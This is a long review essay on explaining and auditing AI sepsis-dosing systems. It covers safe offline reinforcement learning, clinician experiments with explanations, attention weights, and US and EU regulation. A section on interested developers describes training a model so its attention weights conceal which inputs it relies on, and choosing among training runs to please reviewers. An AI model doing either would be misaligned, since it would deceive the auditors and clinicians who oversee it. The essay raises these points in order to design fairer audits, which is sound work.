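In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues define danger using medical knowledge. Their system, OGSRL, has a safety cost that encodes physiological limits. Its "guardian" keeps the policy within combinations of patient states and treatments that the clinical data support. This addresses the failure Tien and colleagues found, where an agent left the region in which the learned reward was accurate.

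Stated limits have a large practical advantage because clinicians can read them and object. If a system counts a mean blood pressure below 65 as unsafe, nobody has to infer the meaning of a high cost from attention weights. Unlike the dose limits in Fang and colleagues' hand-written rule, a limit on the patient's condition also allows the policy to use a high dose when the patient needs it to maintain blood pressure. But such a limit covers only the harms that someone thought to write down, and it doesn't show whether treatment caused the dangerous state. A patient whose pressure falls below the limit may be reacting badly to a drug, or may be bleeding despite excellent care.

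Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with doctors' decisions, also on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They estimated this from past records rather than testing it in a trial. In the group that Fatemi and colleagues studied, where 9.6% of patients died, a reduction of that size would lower mortality to about 2%. An effect this large from better treatment choices alone is a reason to suspect the estimate, since the results for the sepsis policies above depended heavily on the estimation method.

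Randomised trials offer a way to test a cost model without this problem. When researchers assign patients to higher or lower doses by chance, the two groups start out about equally ill, so a later difference in deaths comes from the treatment. An analyst could run the cost model on both groups' records and check whether it gives higher costs to the group with more deaths, and whether the extra cost falls on the windows in which the doses differed. A model that scores only severity would fail the second check in the first windows after the doses diverge, because the patients' conditions would not yet have had time to differ. Unlike checking for agreement with doctors' habits, this would test whether the treatment was dangerous, but only for doses that have been tried in a trial. A single trial may also be too small to show a difference in deaths.

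## Studies of clinicians who are shown explanations

In a hospital, a doctor would probably see the cost model's prediction and choose the treatment, so a model that is wrong about danger would do most of its harm when doctors believed it. One argument for showing attention weights is that they would help doctors catch such mistakes. If a burst of routine blood tests triggered an alarm, the doctor would see the attention peak, recognise that nothing dangerous had happened in that window, and ignore the alarm. Researchers can test this idea by giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and measuring how often they follow it.

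### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected, and described what they would want to know.

The clinicians wanted to see which of the patient's measurements had led to the alarm, so that they could compare these with their own reasoning, especially when they disagreed with the model. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was and whether the model lacked relevant information, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept an imperfectly accurate model if they understood where it was weak. Examples of similar past patients, a common type of explanation, did not appeal to them when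 they had little time to act.

Clinicians in intensive care also wanted to see which change in the patient's condition had produced the prediction. A plot of attention weights over time only points to a four-hour window, even though it looks like what they asked for. The clinician still has to work out which measurement in that window mattered and whether it raised or lowered the predicted cost. Tonekaboni and colleagues list attention among existing methods for explaining predictions over time but warn, citing Jain and Wallace, that it can produce inconsistent explanations.

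The ten participants already knew something about machine learning and were discussing a hypothetical tool. They also saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A plausible explanation serves that purpose even if it is unfaithful, so clinicians could be satisfied with explanations that do nothing to protect patients.

### Whether explanations expose a wrong model

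An explanation that helps doctors catch a model's mistakes has to make them more sceptical of wrong advice without making them just as sceptical of right advice. Average accuracy doesn't measure this, because it can improve even when doctors catch fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gives right advice for 90 patients and wrong advice for 10, and doctors follow 70% of its advice in both groups. They make the right decision for 66 patients, following 63 pieces of right advice and rejecting 3 pieces of wrong advice. If an explanation makes all the advice more persuasive, so that they follow 80% of it in both groups, they make the right decision for 74 patients but reject only 2 pieces of wrong advice.

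Some favourable results are open to this objection. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, a limitation it acknowledges. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a more relevant experiment, in which explanations improved clinicians' performance on a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations. But that measure combined following correct recommendations with rejecting incorrect ones, as the totals of 66 and 74 above do.

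Clinicians need help recognizing when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

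The most informative test of whether explanations help is a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. The University of Michigan describes it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the causes of respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with ratings from a standard model and three with ratings from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, a biased model might rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

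Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and this difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

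Unfaithful explanations can't be the whole reason. Some of the heat maps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians could see evidence of the bias. But a clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out from one patient's X-ray that the model is relying on age, so even a perfectly faithful map might not expose the fault. A doctor would have the same difficulty with an attention peak over a window full of blood tests.

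Reviews from 2026 suggest that this result is not unusual. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The results were mostly positive when researchers asked whether explanations were understandable (25 of 33 studies) or useful in practice (20 of 22). Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the model got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

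In one of the two studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, although the researchers had included deliberate errors. In the other, with 28 participants, adding more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this kind of result the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust, even in incorrect advice.

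Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians think. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases to compare with the patient. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so the benefit is far from certain. It is plausible, though, because an argument against a diagnosis gives clinicians a reason to doubt it, which they don't get from a heat map that shows them where to look.

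### Doctors who get advice on sepsis

Unlike diagnosing an X-ray, choosing a dose often has no agreed right answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on sepsis treatment. In it, 228 critical care physicians in the United States each reviewed up to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they chose a combination of fluids and vasopressors for the next four hours. Five experts had already rated every option, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

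The AI estimated the risk of each treatment from the death rate among similar patients who had received it. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three forms of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
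|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups differed significantly from unaided physicians, but physicians who saw a recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendations were often poor. Physicians seem to have used the recommendations as a starting point. When a recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

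The options to avoid are the closest of the three to a cost model's output, because they mark a treatment as dangerous. False warnings put physicians off good treatments, which they chose 4.1% of the time when warned against them and 15.5% of the time when they had no AI. The risk estimates came from death rates, so confounding by indication could easily produce such warnings.

Sivaraman and colleagues compared forms of advice rather than explanations, so their experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have exposed the false warnings. But it suggests why a recommendation might be easier to correct than a warning. A physician can compare a recommended dose with the one they had in mind and choose one in between. A warning offers no alternative, and an attention peak doesn't even refer to a particular treatment.

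An earlier experiment did test explanations of sepsis advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for patients from MIMIC-III. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the doses suggested by a reinforcement learning system, or those doses with an explanation.

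Doctors changed their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when they saw only the suggested doses, and by 85 when they also saw the explanation. For vasopressors, the change was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Some of each change may be noise, because the researchers counted differences in either direction as positive, but this is equally true with and without explanations. The explanation therefore had no visible effect on how strongly the advice influenced doctors.

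The content of the explanation may be partly responsible. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This might help a doctor understand why the system put the patient in that group, but it did not justify the suggested dose. Some doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

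Nagendran and colleagues also asked the doctors how useful they found the explanations. The average rating was about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital therefore can't use doctors' ratings of an explanation to find out whether it affects treatment.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic experiment. It put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients. The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including physicians who asked for senior help raises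 the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%.

The physicians did much better than the radiologists did with wrong suggestions, probably because an extreme dose is easier to recognise than a slightly wrong mammogram rating. A cost model's mistakes may be more like the slightly wrong rating. The physicians always saw four types of explanation with the recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught fewer errors without the explanations.

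Eye-tracking gives some indirect evidence. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of these physicians looked. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. Although the first figure is a quarter higher, the researchers interpret the result as no clear increase in attention to the explanations. They acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a difference reliably. Physicians may have used the explanations to spot unsafe advice, or they may have relied entirely on their own judgement of the dose.

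### How much of this applies to attention weights

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) recruited 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool and showed them how an image classifier labelled photographs of birds. One group saw only the labels. Each of the other eight groups also saw explanations from a different method. The participants then had to predict which images the classifier would label correctly.

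Predicting a cost model's failures is a good test, because a doctor who could do it would know when to overrule the model. None of the five methods that produced heat maps helped participants significantly more than seeing no explanation. Two other methods did help. One named the concepts that mattered to the classifier, such as stripes, and the other showed how the image would have to change for the label to change.

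However, Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heat map of the important parts of an image. Their five methods compute these maps separately from the classifier's own calculation, for instance by using gradients or altering parts of the image. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer, so the experiment did not test attention weights, and its participants were not clinicians. The result supports the X-ray study's conclusion that people find it hard to predict a model's mistakes from a heat map.

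Very little research on clinicians concerns attention weights. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only two used attention maps. None of the sepsis experiments above showed doctors attention weights over time. The closest evidence comes from a study of language models by Pruthi and colleagues, in which the three students failed to notice that a model relied on gender when its attention weights had been trained to hide this.

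The other findings probably still apply in part. An attention plot has the same main weakness as an X-ray heat map: it shows a location, but the reader has to guess the reason. It also has a weakness of its own if the weights aren't faithful. But an attention plot over a hospital stay may be easier to check than a highlighted patch of bone, since a doctor can open the record for the highlighted window and read what happened.

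A trial using past sepsis cases could settle this without putting patients at risk. Researchers would need cases in which they knew the cost model was wrong, for example because they had trained it to treat frequent blood tests as a sign of danger. They would show some doctors only the predicted cost, others the cost with the attention weights, and a third group the cost with those weights shuffled among the windows. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar control, giving clinicians shuffled explanations of insulin doses without telling them. If doctors rejected false alarms equally often with real and shuffled weights, the real weights would not be helping them. The researchers would also have to report how often doctors rejected true alarms, because doctors who became suspicious of every alarm would reject more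 false ones too.

### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that hospitals should not rely on explanations of individual predictions, because current methods fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. People hope explanations will earn clinicians' trust and make the model's decisions transparent. Ghassemi and colleagues consider rigorous validation a more direct way to do both, which means testing the model on new patients where it was developed and elsewhere. They also caution against requiring models to be explainable before they are used in clinical care. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) likewise argues that the benefits of explainable AI are not what they appear.

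The problem is worst when a doctor is treating an individual patient. Suppose attention weights identify the window that mattered for 80% of patients. A researcher studying 1,000 patients could learn a lot from them, but a doctor treating one patient can't tell whether the weights are misleading in that case, because the plot looks equally clear either way. If it highlights a window the doctor was already worried about, it will seem to confirm a prediction that may be wrong. Validation avoids this problem because it measures whether the model's predictions come true. Doctors already rely on similar evidence when they prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands but that trials have shown to work.

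The experiments since 2021 mostly support the first half of this argument, but the second half is harder to apply to sepsis. Sivaraman and colleagues validated their model on 6,928 patients it had not seen in training, and its recommendations scored better than the doctors' actual decisions. But the advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, who are among the patients doctors would most want advice about. The overall score does not show this. It also came from weighted importance sampling, one of the two methods that ranked Fang and colleagues' policies in contradictory orders. Doctors can rely on validation only if it covers the patients for whom they will use the model and the measure of success is reliable.

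One reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that explanations help developers find faults. In the earlier examples, saliency maps helped Tien and colleagues discover why their robot was spinning, and readable rules exposed the false belief that asthma protects pneumonia patients. Developers are in a much better position than doctors to use such clues, because they can compare hundreds of cases and run tests. A developer who saw heat maps highlight bone in one elderly patient after another would have a good chance of noticing the pattern, and could then delete the suspicious input to test whether the model depends on it. This is a good reason to give developers attention weights, but it doesn't show that doctors would benefit from seeing them.

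Another reply is that clinicians need some grounds for overriding a system. A doctor can learn from validation that a model is wrong for one patient in twenty, but not whether it is wrong for the patient they are treating. One emergency doctor told Tonekaboni and colleagues that staff would be "nervous" if a model departed from the clinical protocol and they didn't know why. A doctor who sees only a score and disagrees with it has to set their own judgement against a number that is usually right.

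Information other than attention weights can also meet this need. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of critical care clinicians using AI for sepsis decisions, found that pointing out a patient's unusual features helped them revise their first assessment. Seeing how estimated risk differed between treatments and what other doctors had done helped them weigh their options. A developer can show the patient's unusual features and other doctors' choices without claiming anything about how the model reached its prediction.

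The clinicians in Toronto asked to be told what information the model lacked, which was an even simpler request. Suppose a cost model gives a low cost to leaving a patient's vasopressor dose unchanged, and a note on the screen says that the model has no data on skin colour or mental state. A doctor who can see that the patient is grey and confused has a specific reason to overrule the model. The note is also certain to be true, because the developer knows exactly what goes into the model.

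## What regulators require and what an audit could accept

A company that wants to sell a sepsis dosing system has to convince regulators as well as doctors. Regulators can ask how the system reaches its recommendations, how well those recommendations work, or both. Regulators in the United States and the European Union go into much more detail about performance, and none of their main texts requires attention weights or any other specific explanation method. A manufacturer that files attention weights does so by choice and has to justify what it concludes from them.

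### Independent review in the United States

US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes minor corrections to one from three weeks earlier. The FDA lists it as final, but it is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

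The fourth criterion seems to leave room for attention weights. The developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends giving clinicians a list of the inputs and a plain-language account of how the algorithm was built and tested, including the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output mention missing or unexpected data for the individual patient, which the clinicians in Toronto also wanted.

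In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians cannot find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. A manufacturer might want to use attention weights to identify these variables, but saying that a variable influenced the recommendation is a dependence claim, which a weight alone doesn't establish. The FDA suggests showing how the logic applied to a patient by methods such as matching the patient's data to criteria in a practice guideline or comparing the patient with a reference database. A clinician can check either one without knowing how the model works internally.

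A sepsis dosing system would probably not qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations were. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a regulated device. According to the National Law Review, the agency used to treat urgency mainly as a problem under the third criterion, which requires software to support a clinician's judgement without directing it. Explanations help less under the new reasoning, because a heat map does not give the clinician more time.

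Even if a manufacturer argued that choosing a dose for the next four hours is less urgent than answering an alarm, the system would still have trouble meeting the first criterion, which excludes software that analyses patterns in signals from monitors. The FDA counts hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as such a pattern, and intensive care records contain many of them.

### Performance data for a regulated device

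The manufacturer would therefore have to apply to market the system as a device. The FDA's recommendations for these applications are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it issued as a draft that January. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

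In the draft, the FDA asks for the device's labelling to include a high-level description of the model's architecture and an explanation of what its output means. Its requests about performance are far more specific. They cover the source and size of the validation data, the study sites, success criteria set in advance, accuracy figures with confidence intervals, and results for important subgroups, including patients with different severities of disease. Such subgroup results revealed the weakness in the sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested.

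The draft describes heat maps as an optional display that users can turn on or off. The manufacturer should describe any such display and its potential effect on users' decisions. The FDA also warns that extra information, such as explainability tools and visualisations, can detract from understanding. A manufacturer that added an attention plot would therefore have to account for it. The natural evidence would be an experiment like the one with chest X-rays and biased models.

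The draft is less careful where it argues for transparency in general. It notes that suitable information can more than double people's willingness to use a device, and that a model card (a short standard summary of a model) can increase users' trust. Both effects appeal to manufacturers, but patients benefit from greater trust only if the device is trustworthy.

In 2024, the FDA and the regulators of Canada and the United Kingdom published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles under which manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and also its logic when that is available. The qualification about logic is sensible because it allows a manufacturer to admit that it has no reliable account of the logic, which is better for doctors than giving them an unreliable one.

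### The AI Act after its postponement

European Union medical device law already requires a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, to assess software that informs treatment decisions. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need this assessment also count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. It summarises the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the official guidance on how the two laws fit together. Manufacturers can use one set of documents and one assessment for both laws if they fully meet the requirements of each. The guidance also covers human oversight and the explainability of AI behaviour, according to GMP Publishing's *EU Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based Medical Devices*, but it creates no legal duties of its own.

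Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, resist relying on it automatically, and override it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account any available interpretation tools.

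Neither article sets a standard of faithfulness for those tools, though the word "correctly" in Article 14 arguably implies one. If an attention plot regularly led doctors to the wrong four hours, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that it helps them interpret the output correctly.

No sepsis dosing system has to comply with either article yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. A system already on the market by then stays exempt until the manufacturer significantly changes its design, although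 systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so medical devices could still face fewer duties.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement does not mention this article, and the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out, so the right already exists formally. However, it covers only the uses in Annex III, and the rules that classify those uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how anyone could use it before then. Even after that date, a sepsis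 patient could rely on it only if the system also did something on the list, such as triaging emergency patients.

### The Court of Justice on explaining a decision

A separate right to an explanation is already in force under European data protection law. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

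The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this requirement by giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

This is the closest any of these authorities comes to describing a method, and the method is a perturbation test. A bank could tell an applicant that the application would have succeeded with two fewer missed payments, and it could check this by running the altered data through its model. A list of attention weights would probably fail the Court's standard, both because it doesn't show how the result would have changed and because few patients or loan applicants would understand it. The word "actually"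 also suggests that a plausible story about the model is not enough.

The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A doctor who considers a recommended dose before prescribing is making the decision, so the right would not normally cover a sepsis patient. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A hospital where doctors accepted nearly every recommended dose could face the same argument.

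The table compares these texts as they stood in December 2026.

| Text | Status | Account of the logic | Proof of performance | Explanation method required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US decision support guidance | Final, not binding | Yes | Yes | None |
| US guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | High-level | Yes, in detail | None |
| Transparency principles | Not binding | When available | Yes | None |
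| AI Act, Article 13 | Medical devices from August 2028 | Where applicable | Yes | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Medical devices from August 2028 | Enough to interpret the output | Limitations only | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | In application, Annex III uses only | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | No | None |
| MDCG 2025-6 | Not binding | Yes | Yes | None |
| C-203/22 | Binding | Yes | No | None, but the effect of different data may be enough |

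### Three sentences in a filing

Suppose a manufacturer trains a dosing policy with a cost model like the Constraint Transformer. For one patient, the cost model gives the seventh of ten four-hour windows an attention weight of 0.41. The manufacturer could write three sentences about that window in its application.

Attention weights are sufficient evidence for the claim "The model attended to this period." An auditor with the trained model and the patient's record can recalculate the weight and check whether it is 0.41. The manufacturer has to state the model version, the layer the weight comes from, and how it averaged over queries and heads, because each of these can change the number.

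Only the development team has a use for the sentence. Knowing that a window had 41% of the attention doesn't help a doctor adjust a dose, unless the doctor takes the figure to mean that the window drove the recommendation or that something went wrong in that window. The sentence belongs in the technical documentation. Showing it on a doctor's screen encourages the doctor to infer a stronger claim, which the manufacturer has not made and would not have to defend.

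The claim that "the recommendation depended on this period" may rest on attention weights from the wrong model. In a system like this, the cost model can shape the policy during training, after which the policy recommends doses on its own. Even if the weights faithfully show how the cost model calculated a predicted cost, they would then not explain the dose, because a different network recommended it.

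The evidence has to come from changing the policy's input. Suppose the policy recommends 0.12 micrograms of vasopressor. The auditor replaces the seventh window with data from similar patients, using a protocol like the earlier one for the cost model, and the recommended dose falls to 0.05 on average. Replacing any other window changes it by about 0.01. The sentence would then be true, and the manufacturer could improve it by including those numbers. If the replacement changed the predicted cost but left the dose at 0.12, the sentence would be false.

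With ten windows, an auditor can test the effect of replacing every window and every pair of windows. This takes 55 tests per patient, or 1,100 runs of the model with 20 donors per test, which is little computation for a model of this size. Attention could in principle help the auditor decide which windows to test first, but such a guide would be more useful for a robot trajectory with 100 steps, which has 4,950 pairs.

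A regulator could also accept attention as a shortcut with a known error rate, as it might accept a quick blood test that usually agrees with a slower one. The manufacturer would run perturbation tests for several hundred patients and print the result next to the plot, for instance that the highlighted period had the largest effect on the recommended dose in 83% of patients. This would be honest and would suit systems in which perturbation tests are too slow to run for every patient. For the sepsis system, displaying the perturbation results themselves would make more sense.

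If the manufacturer claims that "this period was dangerous", it has to say whether it means that the patient was likely to die or that the treatment made death more likely. It can support the first meaning with outcome data from new patients, such as the share who died within 24 hours of a similar score. The second requires comparing treatments in equally ill patients, ideally in a randomised trial. Attention weights and perturbation tests are not evidence for either meaning, because they describe only the model.

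Even excellent data would rarely prove the sentence about a single patient's four hours, because nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient on another dose. The manufacturer could usually defend only a statement about groups, for example that in a trial, patients in a similar condition died more often on the higher dose. An auditor should reject the original sentence and ask for a statement about groups instead.

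### A developer with an interest in the result

The auditor has to match each sentence to its evidence, which is harder because the party that supplies the explanation usually wants the system approved. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this incentive undermines explanations that a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. The paper contrasts a developer who is debugging a model, and has no reason to deceive anyone, with parties whose interests are opposed, such as a lender and a rejected applicant.

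Bordt and colleagues argue that different explanation methods, or one method with different settings, can give different reasons for the same decision, and that there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. Whoever produces the explanation can therefore pick a convenient one that nobody could prove false. An outsider without access to the model cannot check it, while an examiner with access can investigate the model directly and has little need for the explanation. They conclude that such explanations do not suit the law's transparency aims, and that regulators should be clearer about what they want explanations to achieve, since other measures may achieve it better.

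A sepsis dosing system can move from one situation to the other. The manufacturer and the hospital both want patients to survive, and during development they may study the same attention plots in good faith. After a patient dies and the family sues, those plots become evidence in a dispute.

A developer can influence what an attention plot shows without reporting a false number. Defenders of attention can reply that the weights are part of the model's own calculation, so there is no separate method to choose, but this is true only of a single weight in a single trained model. The developer still decides which layer to show and how to combine the heads. It can also train the model so that its attention weights don't reveal which inputs it uses, as Pruthi and colleagues did, or choose among training runs. If one run in five produces plots that clinicians like, a developer who trains eight models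 has an 83% chance of getting at least one model that does.

Regulators can prevent developers from choosing a convenient explanation by specifying the method and its settings in advance and having an auditor run it. But this also gives the auditor the access that Bordt and colleagues say makes an explanation redundant. I think they are right about the sepsis system, where the auditor can test every window. Their point is weaker for very large models, because direct investigation needs a starting point and an explanation can provide one.

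Another reply is that a written explanation commits the developer to a claim. Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a company that answers their requests with incorrect or misleading information. The threat of a fine deters false claims about dependence, because a later test can show that the recommendation did not depend on the period. It does little to deter misleading claims about attention weights, because a developer who trained a model to hide its use of blood tests could truthfully report that their weights were close to zero.

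### Access and tests fixed in advance

How much an auditor can check depends on their access. An auditor who has only the manufacturer's documents has to take every claim about the model on trust. One who can submit altered patient records and read the recommended doses can run the perturbation tests, even without seeing inside the model. To check an attention weight, the auditor needs the trained model itself, so a claim about attention is harder for an outsider to verify even though it is the weaker claim. With the training data and the records of all training runs, the auditor could also check whether the developer had selected among models and what the labels "safe" and "unsafe" meant.

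Once the AI Act's rules for medical devices apply, a notified body can examine the training and test data and carry out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's. It can demand the trained model and its parameters only if other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. This order suits an auditor who wants to run perturbation tests, because those come before access to the parameters.

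The Parliament and Council gave stronger powers to the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor for AI. It can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. But these powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a specialised sepsis model would normally fall outside them.

Access is of limited use if the developer can prepare for the test or argue about the result afterwards. A fair procedure could run as follows:

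1. The developer deposits a digital fingerprint of the trained model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The auditor writes down the tests, the comparison windows and the thresholds for failure, and deposits them with the regulator.
3. The auditor selects patients from a hospital whose records the developer has never had.
4. The auditor runs the tests on the deposited model and publishes all the results, including failures.

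A hospital can also use the fingerprint to confirm that it received the model that passed the audit. Fixing the thresholds early protects against a lenient auditor as well as a persuasive developer. This matters in Europe because manufacturers choose their notified body and pay its fees.

The developer should be allowed to see the general design of the tests beforehand and object to it. A replacement window that looks reasonable to an auditor may be medically impossible, and the developer's staff may be the first to notice. The staff should not see the patients or the exact windows, because they could then adjust the model to pass.

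### Reviewing the decisions instead

Regulators can also supervise a system without examining how it reaches its decisions. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

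This oversight does not depend on a faithful explanation, because the physician decides whether the prescription is right by comparing it with the patient. A developer could not use an attractive heat map to get a bad prescription past a careful reviewer who judged the case before seeing the map.

The number of patients checked limits what such a review can find. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake, and an 8% chance that the first 500 include none. This may be acceptable for an acne cream, because most mistakes are mild and the patient can stop using it, but a sepsis system could kill someone with a single wrong dose. Reviewers would have to check about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000.

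Reviewers of sepsis treatment would also disagree with each other more. Unaided physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues matched the experts' top choice less than half the time. A reviewer's objection to a dose would therefore be weak evidence that the dose was wrong. Knowing that the patient died could also make a dose look worse. A hospital could have several physicians review each case independently, with the outcome hidden, and prioritize cases where the system's dose was furthest from what doctors usually prescribe.
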